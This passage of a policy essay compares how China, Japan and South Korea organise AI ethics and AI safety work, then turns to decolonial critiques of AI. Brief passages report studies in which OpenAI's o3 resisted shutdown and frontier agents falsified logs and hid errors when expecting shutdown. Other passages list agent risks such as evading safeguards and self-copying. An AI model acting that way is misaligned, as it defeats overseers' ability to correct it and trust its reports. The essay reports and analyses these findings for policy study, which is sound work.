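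Staff of the bodies that drafted the Framework sounded more like conventional security officials. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei of the CAC centre called for regular professional testing for poisoned training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and weak guardrails. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system where companies assess themselves, third parties check the results and regulators do spot checks. Neither mentioned loss of control in the remarks CNR quotes, though better guardrails and outside checks could help prevent it.

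### The generative AI standard of 2025

A company that wants to launch a chatbot in China must first file the model with the CAC and meet the regulator's standards. These requirements are more pressing than the Framework. The CAC released standards for generative AI in March 2025, and they took effect that November. Alex Colville describes them in an article for the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language.

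Developers must guard against 31 "main safety and security risks" (主要安全风险). The list starts with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity and social stability, promoting terrorism and extremism, and endangering national security. Colville acknowledges that some of the other risks match international standards. To check a model, the developer must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least once a month. The questions must cover every language and type of content the service supports. This is a form of red-teaming, though safety researchers usually look for different failures.

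A sample question set, written partly by a body that helped draft the standard, shows what the top category means in practice. It classes advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and academic research or public art as possible extremism. Colville then asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models recommended none and praised the government's work instead. Alibaba's suggested some but also promoted official initiatives. The test was small, but the answers are what one would expect from the sample set.

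### Whether Chinese and Western views are converging

Sheehan and Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, see growing attention in China to the risks that the safety camp stresses, but Colville doubts that this amounts to convergence. They disagree most clearly about a pledge on AI 安全 that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024. Singer saw in it "a surprising consensus" with Western developers on safeguards. Colville replies that ten of the signatories already knew what officials meant by 安全, because they contributed to the 2025 standard, which had been in preparation since at least February 2024.

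This is a good reason not to take the word "safety" in the pledge at face value. It doesn't show that the companies were insincere about catastrophic risks, since a company can censor its chatbot and also test whether it will help with weapons. Sheehan and Singer accept that control of political content has driven China's binding AI rules and will probably continue to be the main influence on them. The remaining dispute is over how much weight to give non-binding documents.

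The binding rules support Colville. The standard puts political content first, and developers must file a model before they can legally launch it. Legislators added a clause on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, but *AI Safety in China* judged that the clause created no new obligations for developers. Even the Framework has so far influenced content most. Sheehan and Singer argue that China turns such guidance into standards quickly, but the finished standards they mention cover the labelling of AI-generated material.

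The Framework is the better source on the direction of official thinking, and it supports Sheehan and Singer. Version 3.0, which came out after they wrote, strengthens their case by treating deception and resistance to shutdown as reported behaviour. The Framework may also have more force than its status suggests. In *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), an interview with the state broadcaster CCTV, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng calls it a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies.

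Sheehan and Singer think TC260 writes about catastrophe mainly for a domestic audience. TC260 released version 2.0 during China's own cybersecurity week rather than at the United Nations meetings a week later, and ten days after the release it invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading AI risks. It may also have foreign readers in mind, since it publishes an English translation, which uses "safety" for 安全 throughout. In *人工智能的最大风险是什么?*, Dong treats the choice of which AI risk to emphasise as strategy. In Dong's account, Americans speak of "existential risks", Europeans of "ethics" and "trustworthy AI", and China of AI safety as a "global public good".

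### CAICT's ranking of loss of control

In November 2025, CAICT proposed ranking AI risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. According to AI Safety in China, it gave loss of control over AGI a medium-to-low priority. CAICT considered this risk very severe but unlikely in the near term, and the technology immature. It rated data leaks from chatbots in some industries higher, at medium priority, because they are likely even though they do less damage.

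CAICT still asks for long-term monitoring and technical preparation, which puts it closer to the EU expert group's 2018 draft than to the French committee's dismissal of AGI. It also observed that foreign evaluations tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values. CAICT is a state institute that helps set the standards, and its observation supports Colville's account of current practice.

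The ranking may change even under CAICT's own method. CAICT gives high priority only to severe and likely risks that existing systems display. Its January 2026 report cites an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model refused to shut down in 7 of 100 tests. Resistance to shutdown could therefore move up the list if CAICT judged it as a fault in current models rather than as part of an AGI scenario.

### Whether one word joins the concerns or blurs them

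The breadth of 安全 makes it easier to connect some problems. In the same January report, CAICT cites an American lawsuit over hiring software that allegedly rejected applicants over forty. The EU would treat this as a fundamental rights issue, and an English-speaking university might assign it to ethics researchers. CAICT lists it under derivative 安全, a few pages after the model that wouldn't shut down. An official who works from such a list has no reason to think that concern about discrimination must come at the expense of concern about models that won't shut down.

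A promise of 安全 is hard to check because the term can mean different things. Two companies could sign the same pledge, one meaning that it filters political speech and the other that it tests for deception, and both could truthfully say they had kept it. A chatbot could also give acceptable answers to all 2,000 questions and still disable its shutdown script, because the questions only test what it says.

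The word also covers an aim that neither camp shares. Many in the ethics camp would count a chatbot's silence about Uyghur culture as a harm, and Colville points out that one safety strategist counts AI that helps authoritarian governments shape opinion as a catastrophic risk. So the Chinese list isn't just the two English-language agendas combined.

On balance, grouping several AI risks under the word 安全 obscures their differences more than it unites them, because Chinese rules treat the risks quite differently. A question bank is compulsory for political content, while the advice on models that deceive or disobey is in a voluntary framework. Chinese officials also use a separate word for ethics, 伦理, and ethics has its own review rules.

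## AI ethics (伦理) in China and whether it forms a separate community

The Chinese government treats 科技伦理 (science and technology ethics) as a field of administration, with responsible ministries, a national register and a procedure for approving projects. The procedure resembles the one for medical research, in which a committee weighs the risks of a proposed trial against its benefits and decides whether it may start. China now requires similar committees for AI projects.

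Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* traces China's ethics review system to a 2022 policy document on science and technology ethics, after which the government made AI a priority alongside the life sciences. Trial measures in 2023 required institutions to review their own projects and added expert review for risky ones. In early April 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and nine other bodies issued separate trial measures for AI.

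Ethics in this sense mostly means organisations reviewing their own projects under state supervision. Many people in the American and British ethics camp instead criticise companies and public agencies from outside. A country could have thousands of ethics committees without having an ethics camp, so the review rules alone can't show whether Chinese ethics specialists form a community separate from safety researchers.

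### How a project gets approved

The 2026 measures cover universities, research institutes, medical institutions and companies whose AI work may affect human dignity, public order, health, the environment or sustainable development. Each must set up an AI ethics committee that includes experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. The draft had required this only "where conditions permit", as Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) points out. An organisation without a suitable committee must hire an outside review centre.

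Suppose a company wants to develop software that ranks job applicants. Before work starts, the project leader submits a description of the algorithm, its data sources and the people it will affect, along with a risk assessment and an emergency plan. At least five committee members meet, and the committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or reject it.

The committee checks six things:

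- whether the project benefits people enough to justify its risks
- whether the training data and design guard against bias
- whether the system copes with unusual conditions, and whether users can steer it or step in
- whether the company discloses how the system works
- whether its logs allow someone to trace a decision
- whether it protects applicants' data

Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) lists fairness and controllability together as points the review should focus on. The same reviewers must therefore ask whether hiring software marks down women and whether a recruiter can overrule it. But controllability here means roughly what an engineer would expect of any reliable product. The criteria don't mention models that deceive their evaluators or resist being switched off.

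Three kinds of project need a second review by government-appointed experts: those involving systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health; models that can sway public opinion or mobilise people; and highly autonomous decision systems for situations that threaten safety or health. The hiring software doesn't seem to fit any of these categories, so it would probably get one review, while a machine that sets insulin doses by itself would get two. The rules count discrimination as an ethical risk, but it does not trigger a second review.

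The measures are still new. In May 2026, MIIT started a pilot programme for AI ethics review and services in selected provinces. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) lists algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence on AI as examples of the growing risks that prompted the programme.

### Who works on both subjects

Some of the best-known people in Chinese AI policy work on both ethics and safety. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, studies AI ethics and directs a Beijing institute that appears to test models for safety. Zeng also signed the 2023 extinction statement and warned the UN Security Council about the same risk. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University chaired the advisory body that published China's "Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence" in 2021, and later co-wrote an article in *Science* that warned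 of an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) report in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that concerns about catastrophic risk first featured significantly in Chinese policy in the 2021 ethics norms, which called for AI to remain under human control at all times. Loss of control therefore entered Chinese policy through an ethics document. In 2024, the cybersecurity standards committee TC260 also classed it as an ethical risk in its first AI framework.

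A more recent example is a report on changing risks and ethical responses in the age of superintelligence, which Yang Qingfeng and colleagues published in July 2026 at an institute for technology ethics at Fudan University in Shanghai. Their advisers included a data scientist, an expert from the national electronics standards institute, and Duan Weiwen, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences.

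These are prominent people, and governments and conference organisers tend to invite the same few experts. Ordinary researchers may mix less. During a two-week visit in July 2026, the host of The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* repeatedly asked whether anyone was basing AI alignment on Confucian thought. One professor answered, "We're all engineers. None of us really studied philosophy." This is one remark from an unnamed person, but it suggests that the engineers who test models and the philosophers who write about ethics have different training and perhaps little contact.

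Co-authorship data would be better evidence of whether AI ethics is a separate community in China than a list of famous names, but Roytburg and Miller don't report separate figures for China. Advising on a report, as the data scientist did at Fudan, is a weaker tie than writing one.

### Ministries, institutes and money

Ethics and 安全 have different lead agencies. MIIT leads on AI ethics, and the Ministry of Science and Technology coordinates ethics supervision across all the sciences. The internet regulator, the CAC, leads on 安全, with TC260 as the main standards body. TC260 recently set up a working group on AI safety, so the specialists on each side also have their own committees.

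The two systems are connected, however. CSET's translation of the draft ethics rules, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, lists the Party's cyberspace office, the same organisation as the CAC, as one of the authors. The final measures let a project skip the second expert review if it already needs registration or approval under the rules for generative AI, recommendation algorithms or deepfakes, and those rules include ethical requirements. The measures also rely on the Cybersecurity Law and other laws for penalties.

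CAICT, the MIIT think tank that ranked loss of control below data leaks, works on both ethics review and 安全 (safety) testing. Concordia AI reports that CAICT plans to develop standards for ethics reviews and may open its own review centre. Elmgren and Guest (2024) found in *Chinese AISI Counterparts* that CAICT's "safety" tests cover gender bias, public morality and violent content. The same employee could plausibly work on both ethics standards and 安全 tests.

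CAICT is also a founding member of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), the closest thing the safety camp has to a national venue. Eight institutions set it up in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. The other seven are Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, and a second research centre under MIIT.

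CnAISDA mainly represents China abroad. Its English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name reverses the order. In mid-2025, its website existed only in English, and Singer and colleagues could find no separate staff or budget. The British institute, by contrast, started with £50 million a year and over 100 staff. Several of CnAISDA's members test models, but the association itself does not.

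It has stayed active since, and in July 2026 it organised a closed-door discussion in Shanghai for more than 70 people, described in *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) by the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, named misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion" as the three main risks of frontier AI, and did not include discrimination. Xue Lan, who had overseen the 2021 ethical norms, gave one of the talks.

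There is less evidence about funding. The Cognitive Revolution's host found no Chinese equivalent of the American safety non-profits that depend on wealthy donors, and concluded that universities do the same work in China. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) also finds that research groups are concentrated in universities, and notes that available donation figures don't show how much reaches independent researchers. Chinese ethics and safety researchers therefore probably depend on similar institutions, but they may compete for different grants.

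### What the safety papers cover

China has a substantial body of safety research. Concordia AI's database contains over 700 technical papers by Chinese authors from April 2023 to November 2025. Concordia counted only a couple of papers a month in 2023, but EconoTimes reports that it counted about 36 in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026. Concordia published the 2026 edition of its annual report, *State of AI Safety in China*, in July with an interactive version of the data.

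The database can't show the relative size of Chinese AI ethics research. Concordia AI explained in a 2024 account of its method that it included only papers about frontier models, mainly large general models and those for scientific research. A study of age bias in a small hiring program would therefore be missing, even if it was presented as safety research. Concordia also noticed that Chinese evaluations, which had earlier concentrated on toxicity, bias and banned content, were increasingly testing for power-seeking and chemical or biological misuse. This shift is some evidence that safety research has developed its own subject matter.

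One recent paper shows how ethical language can appear in this work. Researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile gave ten frontier models dilemmas in which an agent could complete its task only by acting maliciously. Eight of the models misbehaved in more than 65% of cases. Some falsified logs and hid errors when they expected to be shut down, and others bent rules out of loyalty to whoever they were serving. The experiment is about deception and resistance to shutdown, which are central topics for the safety camp, but Concordia AI summarises the finding as agents putting tasks before "ethical constraints".

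The official ethics rules, then, combine concerns that technical researchers tend to study separately.

### What people worried about online before 2021

An older study, *Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China* (Mao and Shi-Kupfer, 2021), examined discussion outside government. It searched for posts about "AI ethics" and "AI morality" up to the end of 2020 and analysed 395 articles from WeChat, where organisations and public figures publish to subscribers, and 372 posts from Zhihu, a question-and-answer site. Researchers wrote 47.1% of the WeChat articles, while members of the general public wrote 65.3% of the Zhihu posts.

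| Concern | Share on WeChat | Share on Zhihu |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility and liability | 18.1% | 4.1% |
| Privacy | 16.5% | 2.9% |
| Bias and discrimination | 16.1% | 4.7% |
| Threats to humanity or human nature | 10.3% | 9.1% |
| Inequality | 8.7% | 9.4% |
| Jobs | 8.0% | 11.7% |
| Human autonomy | 7.4% | 9.4% |
| Systems nobody can explain | 5.6% | 2.3% |

The 9.1% for humanity on Zhihu may be a misprint. Mao and Shi-Kupfer call jobs the second most common concern there, and elsewhere describe the future of humanity as a particular emphasis of the site. Their Zhihu figures also add up to only about 54%.

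People who wrote about "AI ethics" on WeChat covered subjects from both AI ethics and AI safety, and often cited both the EU's guidelines on trustworthy AI and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The most prolific authors included Zeng Yi, Duan Weiwen and Chen Xiaoping, who runs a robotics laboratory. The clearest contrast between platforms was that WeChat authors wrote more about harms to individuals, while Zhihu users worried more about society as a whole. Ordinary users in this sample were at least as interested in catastrophe as the academics were, although many took their ideas from science fiction. In English-speaking countries, by contrast, critics often describe catastrophe as the concern of a privileged few.

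The study covers the years before ChatGPT and the 2023 quarrel, so it can't show how Chinese researchers reacted to either. Its search terms were also more likely to find people who already used the word "ethics".

### Hostility and the meaning of silence

Chinese officials and state media have attacked some foreign warnings about advanced AI. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, describes the reaction in September 2026 when leaders of American AI companies called for slower development. The foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering", and state media called it a "Cold War playbook". The same month, Xi Jinping said AI must stay under human control. The attacks were about American motives, so they are weak evidence of how Chinese ethics scholars regard Chinese safety researchers.

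Those two groups could also be quarrelling out of public view. Mao and Shi-Kupfer warn that censors remove posts and that paid commentators steer discussion. Among the WeChat authors they studied, they found no organisation devoted to AI governance and only one Chinese environmental group. CSET's translators explain that every Chinese "social organisation" has to register with the government and accept supervision by the Party or a state body. A Chinese version of AI Now, which could accuse safety researchers of helping companies avoid scrutiny, would have to follow these rules.

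The absence of a public quarrel is weaker evidence that the two groups get along if a quarrel would be likely to stay private. Suppose we start with a 50% chance that they are quarrelling. If a quarrel had an 80% chance of becoming public, hearing of none should lower our estimate to about 17%. If censorship and worries about careers cut the chance of publicity to 30%, our estimate should fall only to about 41%. These numbers are invented, but the second case is probably closer to the situation in China.

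Chinese experts disagree in public about AI, so their silence on a topic is somewhat more informative than it would be under complete censorship. Three groups of legal scholars have published rival drafts of a national AI law, while articles in state media have argued against passing one. Public anger can also affect policy. In 2018, the company Megvii showed a system that monitored pupils' faces and emotions in class. After heavy criticism online, the Ministry of Education said it intended to regulate AI in schools.

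But some subjects are safer to discuss than others. When the WeChat authors discussed biased AI, most of their examples came from abroad, such as Amazon's recruiting software. The only Chinese cases of discriminatory use that Mao and Shi-Kupfer mention involved commercial platforms charging customers different prices. A scholar could probably argue in public that bias deserves more funding than loss of control, but it would be much riskier to cite the Chinese police's use of facial recognition as support. Such surveillance is one of the ethics camp's main subjects in the United States and Britain.

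## Human-centred AI in Japan and South Korea

Critics in Japan and South Korea can publicly attack a ministry, a company or the police at much less risk than scholars in China. A quarrel between ethics and safety researchers in either country would probably become public, at least in Japanese or Korean, so the lack of a visible one is better evidence that none exists than the same lack in China. The Japanese and South Korean governments both say they want "human-centred" AI, a phrase Japan defined first.

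### What "human-centred" covers in Japan

In Japanese policy, AI is human-centred if it respects fundamental rights, extends people's abilities and lets them decide how to use it. The government adopted this idea in March 2019 in the Cabinet Office's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*. The document is based on three values: dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability. It sets out seven principles: human-centred use, education, privacy, security, fair competition, innovation, and a combined principle of fairness, accountability and transparency.

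Most of this would suit the ethics camp. Hiring software, for example, should not discriminate by race, gender, age or religion, and people should get an explanation appropriate to the case. The text also warns against a society that depends too much on AI or uses it to control how people behave.

The document doesn't address loss of control over AI. The security principle comes closest, since it states that current AI can't always handle rare events or deliberate attacks. The introduction mentions threats to "the survival of humankind", but these are environmental damage, inequality and the depletion of resources. It presents AI as a way to help rescue society from them.

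Japanese officials already knew about the problem of control. The communications ministry's draft guidelines for AI research, published in July 2017 (Ichikawa, 2025), included controllability among their nine principles. The council behind the 2019 text included people who disagreed about the long-term risk. Hiroshi Yamakawa, who ran an AI laboratory at the media company Dwango, later helped set up the AI Alignment Network, a Japanese group that works on aligning advanced AI with human values. Yutaka Matsuo, a deep learning researcher, had written in a 2015 book that the idea of AI conquering humanity was a fantasy for the time being.

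In Brussels, a group with a similar mix of views argued over artificial general intelligence and recorded the disagreement in a footnote. The Japanese text has no such footnote. The Japanese members may have thought the subject not worth a fight, or they may have argued about it and left it out. The council's rules made its meetings public by default and required the chair to publish what members discussed, so a historian could find out which.

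Some European funders also use the phrase. According to Times Higher Education's *New research alliance cements global split on AI ethics* (2019), German, French and Japanese funding agencies put an initial €7.4 million into joint research on "human-centred" AI. They invited projects on fair data and on avoiding segmentation by gender and age, as well as on machine learning and computer vision.

### The Hiroshima Process and the 2025 law

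Catastrophic risks became prominent in Japanese AI policy partly through diplomacy. Japan chaired the G7 group of rich democracies in 2023 and launched the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Under the code, developers should check whether their models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or could copy themselves. The code lists these risks alongside harmful bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy. Other governments negotiated the code with Japan, so it is only indirect evidence of how Japanese experts group the risks.

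Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 is mainly about growth. It lets the government investigate harmful uses of AI and advise companies, but contains no penalties. The Act also requires a national AI plan. The Cabinet adopted the first in December 2025 and soon replaced it with *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026).

The new plan still cites the 2019 principles, under the heading "Promoting innovation while mitigating risks". It aims to make Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world", and hopes AI will help with a shrinking population and stagnant wages. It sorts risks into three classes:

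- technical risks, such as large failures caused by a chain of malfunctions
- social risks, such as unclear responsibility and effects on employment
- national security risks, such as cyberattacks that AI agents carry out by themselves

The plan doesn't divide the issues as either the ethics or the safety camp would. It promises more advice services for people harmed by AI, which an ethics campaigner might have asked for, but it gives much more detail on cyberattacks and assigns 12 government bodies to deal with them. Computer Weekly connects the revision to models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which can find and exploit unknown software flaws.

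### One institute for bias and runaway agents

The Japan AI Safety Institute, which opened in 2024, counts fairness as part of safety. Its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) defines AI safety as a human-centred state that combines safety, fairness, privacy, security and transparency. In Japanese, the institute calls the whole セーフティ, an English loanword, and uses the ordinary word 安全性 for one part of it, avoiding harm to life, health, property and the environment. Using two words avoids some of the ambiguity of the Chinese 安全.

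The institute's guide for companies, *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド* (2026) ("guide to evaluation perspectives on AI safety"), turns the definition into tests. For example, a company building an AI agent that reads job applications and writes to candidates could test for fairness by changing an applicant's gender or age and seeing whether the result changes. It should also check whether the agent's memory of past conversations is making it more biased.

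Another part of the guide covers harmful output, and its examples include both information useful for nuclear or biological attacks and discriminatory language. A section added in July 2026 covers agents that act on their own. The company should be able to notice when its agent drifts from the original goal, and a person should be able to stop it.

The guide's appendix comes closer to the safety camp's concerns. According to a summary of the guide, the institute collected over 200 descriptions of risk from 34 documents on AI agents. The resulting list includes agents that have goals people didn't intend, get around safeguards, or copy themselves until nobody can control their number. One body in Japan therefore works on both fairness and the safety camp's subjects.

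The institute's concerns about these subjects are more modest than the safety camp's. It expects self-copying agents to cause exhausted computing resources and unexpected chain reactions, which are far less severe than human extinction. Its guide deals mainly with effects on users and connected systems, and leaves most effects on wider society for further discussion. An ethics researcher who studies what happens to older workers when every employer buys the same software would also find it too narrow.

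The combination of ethics and safety came partly from abroad. The institute based its guide on Japanese business guidelines, but it also used American, British and Singaporean documents, and its note on what counts as a social risk cites the British AI Safety Institute. Material for a list covering both ethics and safety was therefore available in English, including from the United States and Britain, where the two camps are supposed to be split.

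The balance may also shift as the institute grows. Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025) reports on its planned expansion, and under the 2026 plan the institute is to evaluate frontier models for threats to national security. If most of the new staff work on these evaluations, fairness will become a smaller part of the institute's work even though the definition stays the same.

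### The Iruda affair

South Korea's best-known AI scandal was about a chatbot's conversations, not catastrophic risk. In December 2020, the start-up Scatter Lab released Iruda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old female student. Some users steered it into sexual conversations, and others published its hateful remarks about lesbians and disabled people. Scatter Lab withdrew it within weeks. The government had adopted national AI ethics standards that put people at the centre in the same month that Iruda was released.

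Scatter Lab had trained Iruda on private messages from KakaoTalk, South Korea's main messaging service. People had submitted these messages to the company's relationship-advice apps without expecting a chatbot to be trained on them. In April 2021, the data protection regulator fined the company 103.3 million won, then a little over US$90,000.

The affair was about hate speech, consent and sexual harassment, which are all ethics subjects, so many South Koreans first encountered AI risk as harm that had already happened to people like them. Hardly anyone involved was talking about loss of control, so the affair didn't set ethical concerns against it.

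### Two sets of duties in one Korean law

South Korea's AI Basic Act covers both kinds of risk. The National Assembly passed it in December 2024 with 260 votes in favour, according to Seoulz's *Korea Leads Global AI Governance With Landmark Basic Act* (2026), and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Its full name, in AJP's English version, refers to both the development of AI and a foundation for trustworthiness.

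The law has one set of duties for sensitive uses and another for very large models, as well as transparency rules for generative AI. The table combines summaries by two law firms, Shin & Kim and Cooley. Cooley's is titled *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026).

| | High-impact AI | High-performance AI |
|---|---|---|
| What brings a system under the rules | A significant effect on life, physical safety or fundamental rights, in listed areas | At least 10^26 floating-point operations in training |
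| Example | Software for recruitment or loan decisions | The largest general-purpose models |
| Main duties | User protection plan, human oversight, records | Risk management and user protection over the system's whole life, reporting |

The computing threshold is ten times the EU's. The science ministry chose it partly because the United States had used the same figure. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that Korean officials described the frontier duties as a world first. That may be true of individual countries, but the EU's duties for such models had applied since August 2025.

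The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out that one system can fall under both sets of rules. If hiring software runs on a sufficiently large model, its operators may have to protect applicants' rights and manage the model's own risks. The protection of rights is weak in one respect, because operators of high-impact AI only have to "make efforts" to assess its effects on fundamental rights before they put it into a product.

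Enforcement has started gently for both. Yoo (2025) reports in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* that the ministry refused to suspend the duties but promised to halt fines temporarily.

South Korea's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 inside ETRI, a state research institute for electronics and telecommunications. Its first director, Kim Myuhng-joo, is a professor of information security who had chaired a government forum on AI ethics policy. His appointment is some evidence that AI ethics and AI safety are not separate communities in South Korea, though he is only one person.

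### What Korean rights groups objected to

Korean civil society groups, including the human rights lawyers' association Minbyun, argued that the law did too little to protect people. They objected that it bans no AI systems outright and that it mostly protects "users", who are often the hospitals, banks or employers that buy a system, while patients and job applicants have few ways to seek redress.

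This dispute is older than the final law. Rights groups had also opposed the approach of earlier Korean bills, which *Towards a Human Rights-Based Approach to Ethical AI Governance in Europe* (2024) describes as "preferential permission and ex-post regulation", meaning letting products onto the market first and dealing with harm afterwards.

South Korea has an active ethics camp. Its opponents were the ministry and the industry, as in the European fight over red lines, and its hostility isn't aimed at safety researchers.

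### Why rivalry might be weak

Government committees may prevent disputes by including people from different backgrounds, but a mixed membership can't be enough by itself. Japan's 2019 council had 25 members, at least 11 of whom held posts at companies such as Sony, Toyota, Hitachi and NEC. Others came from universities, state research institutes and the medical association. The EU's expert group was just as mixed, yet two of its members reportedly threatened to leave over long-term risk.

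The size of the advocacy sector better explains the lack of a quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety in Japan than in South Korea. No human rights or consumer organisation had a seat on the Japanese council, so no member had the role of accusing the others of neglecting present harm. South Korea has vocal rights groups but doesn't seem to have the quarrel either. A better explanation for both countries may be that the safety camp is small. Japan's AI Alignment Network shows that the camp exists, and Matsuo's book shows that prominent people have publicly dismissed its forecasts, but neither is a sign of two organised groups trying to discredit each other.

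Ministries and companies in both countries want growth. Japan's safety institute runs a task force with about ten AI businesses, and in its April 2026 summary of that work, the institute warns against "safe but inconvenient AI" as well as unsafe AI. An official who shares this concern could see both bias tests and tests for dangerous knowledge as burdens to limit, which would give ethics and safety researchers a common opponent. However, the American and British governments also want growth, and the two camps still quarrelled there. Growth could matter more in Japan because the state brings the experts together and sets their task, but establishing this would require a direct comparison of how such committees work.

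The cultural explanation is probably the weakest, though it is the most popular. It holds that Japanese people don't fear intelligent machines because they grew up with friendly robots such as Astro Boy and a religious tradition in which objects have spirits. In a survey published in 2007, Christoph Bartneck and colleagues found that Japanese participants were less positive about robots than this stereotype suggests, and that Americans were the most positive.

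Official Japanese texts also express unease about closeness to machines. The 2019 principles warn against over-dependence, and the safety institute's guide raises the concern that people may become emotionally dependent on AI agents. In South Korea, a friendly chatbot caused the country's best-known AI scandal. Even if the fondness for robots is real, it would explain only why few people worry about a machine takeover, not why those who do worry get along with people who study discrimination.

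## Coloniality and data colonialism as criticisms of both camps

Japan and South Korea build their own AI models and write their own AI laws, but most countries in the Global South depend on AI from abroad. Some researchers describe that dependence as colonial. They criticize the ethics camp for principles that people in rich countries wrote for everyone, and the safety camp for a debate in which a few companies and governments decide what risks "humanity" should run.

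### Three concepts and one office in Nairobi

*Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) defines historical colonialism as taking territory, exploiting its resources and its people's labour, and directly controlling its social structures. Coloniality is what survives of colonialism after the colonial rulers leave. The Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano saw it in four areas of life: authority, the economy, gender and sexuality, and knowledge. *Data colonialism* (Couldry and Mejias, 2018) sets out the newer thesis that turning people's lives into data for profit is itself a new colonial appropriation, comparable to the seizure of land.

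Sama, an outsourcing company in Nairobi, shows the difference. Its staff labelled data for OpenAI and Meta, sorting examples so that a model could learn from them. A 2023 TIME investigation, cited by Computer Weekly, found that OpenAI paid workers in Kenya between $1.32 and $2 an hour to review toxic material.

Coloniality describes OpenAI's arrangement with Sama in Kenya better than colonialism in the historical sense, since OpenAI governs no territory there. Computer Weekly attributes Nairobi's appeal to its high unemployment, educated young people and many English speakers. Kenya was a British colony until 1963, and British rule brought English and, on a decolonial reading, part of the economic gap that makes $2 an hour acceptable. Sama also ran a hub where staff removed posts that broke Facebook's rules, so Africans were enforcing standards that an American company had written.

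Data colonialism concerns the material that labellers view. According to news reports in March 2026, some Kenyan labellers had to watch footage from Meta's smart glasses, including footage of wearers using the toilet. Those wearers could have lived anywhere. If Meta paid an American $40 an hour to watch the same footage, the coloniality would largely disappear, but the data colonialism would remain.

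### Mohamed, Png and Isaac on inherited power

*Decolonial AI* starts from the premise that colonial rule left behind unequal institutions and labour markets, as well as ideas about whose knowledge counts. Developers build AI from data and labour shaped by these inequalities, and deploy it in societies that are still unequal. Unless somebody intervenes, the systems will reproduce the same inequalities. The paper concludes that AI researchers need to understand colonial history to foresee harm.

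Mohamed and colleagues sort the harm into three kinds. Algorithmic oppression is the unjust treatment of a social group through automated decisions. Algorithmic exploitation includes low-paid labelling and testing unfinished products on people with weaker legal protection. Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, tested its tools on elections in Nigeria in 2015 and Kenya in 2017, partly because data protection law was weaker there than in Britain. In algorithmic dispossession, rules and policies concentrate power or assets in a minority, for example when rich countries write AI standards that poorer ones later have to adopt.

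The link between colonial history and present-day AI is the hardest step to establish. As partial evidence of a colonial imprint, the paper notes that many labellers live in former colonies. But most poor countries are former colonies, so a company seeking only low wages would hire in the same places. A better test would compare former colonies with equally poor places that were never colonised. Colonial history may still explain why wages are low, and the paper cites economic research that links present inequality to past colonial activity.

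### Couldry and Mejias on data as land

The data colonialism thesis makes a stronger claim. Couldry and Mejias (2021) restate it in *The decolonial turn in data and technology research*, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Capitalism grew out of colonialism, because slavery and plantations supplied the resources for industry.
2. The core of colonialism was a vision in which a few people claimed the world's resources in the name of universal reason. Violence was one method among several.
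3. Companies now take data from ordinary life all over the world and justify it in similarly universal terms.
4. Data extraction is therefore a new stage of colonialism.

They mean this literally, whereas the geographers who proposed the term in 2016 meant it as a metaphor. Since the thesis is about what companies take rather than where they take it, it covers people in New York as well as Nairobi. They also identify two centres of power, the West and China. Other scholars use narrower terms. Michael Kwet's "digital colonialism" is about American technology companies in the Global South, and Mirca Madianou's "technocolonialism" is about data in humanitarian work.

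The argument depends mostly on its second premise. Someone who thinks colonialism requires ruling a conquered people can accept the first and third premises and still reject the conclusion.

### Birhane on imported software

Birhane's *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020) makes a more concrete argument. Western companies control much of Africa's digital infrastructure. Their products carry assumptions from the places where engineers designed them and may fail elsewhere. Birhane compares them to mammograms, which reduce deaths from breast cancer in rich countries but work less well in sub-Saharan Africa, where patients are younger, see a doctor later and have fewer treatments available. Imports also discourage local products, which deepens dependence on Western companies, and much of the profit goes abroad. Birhane concludes that companies now seek the kind of control over African societies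 that colonial states once had.

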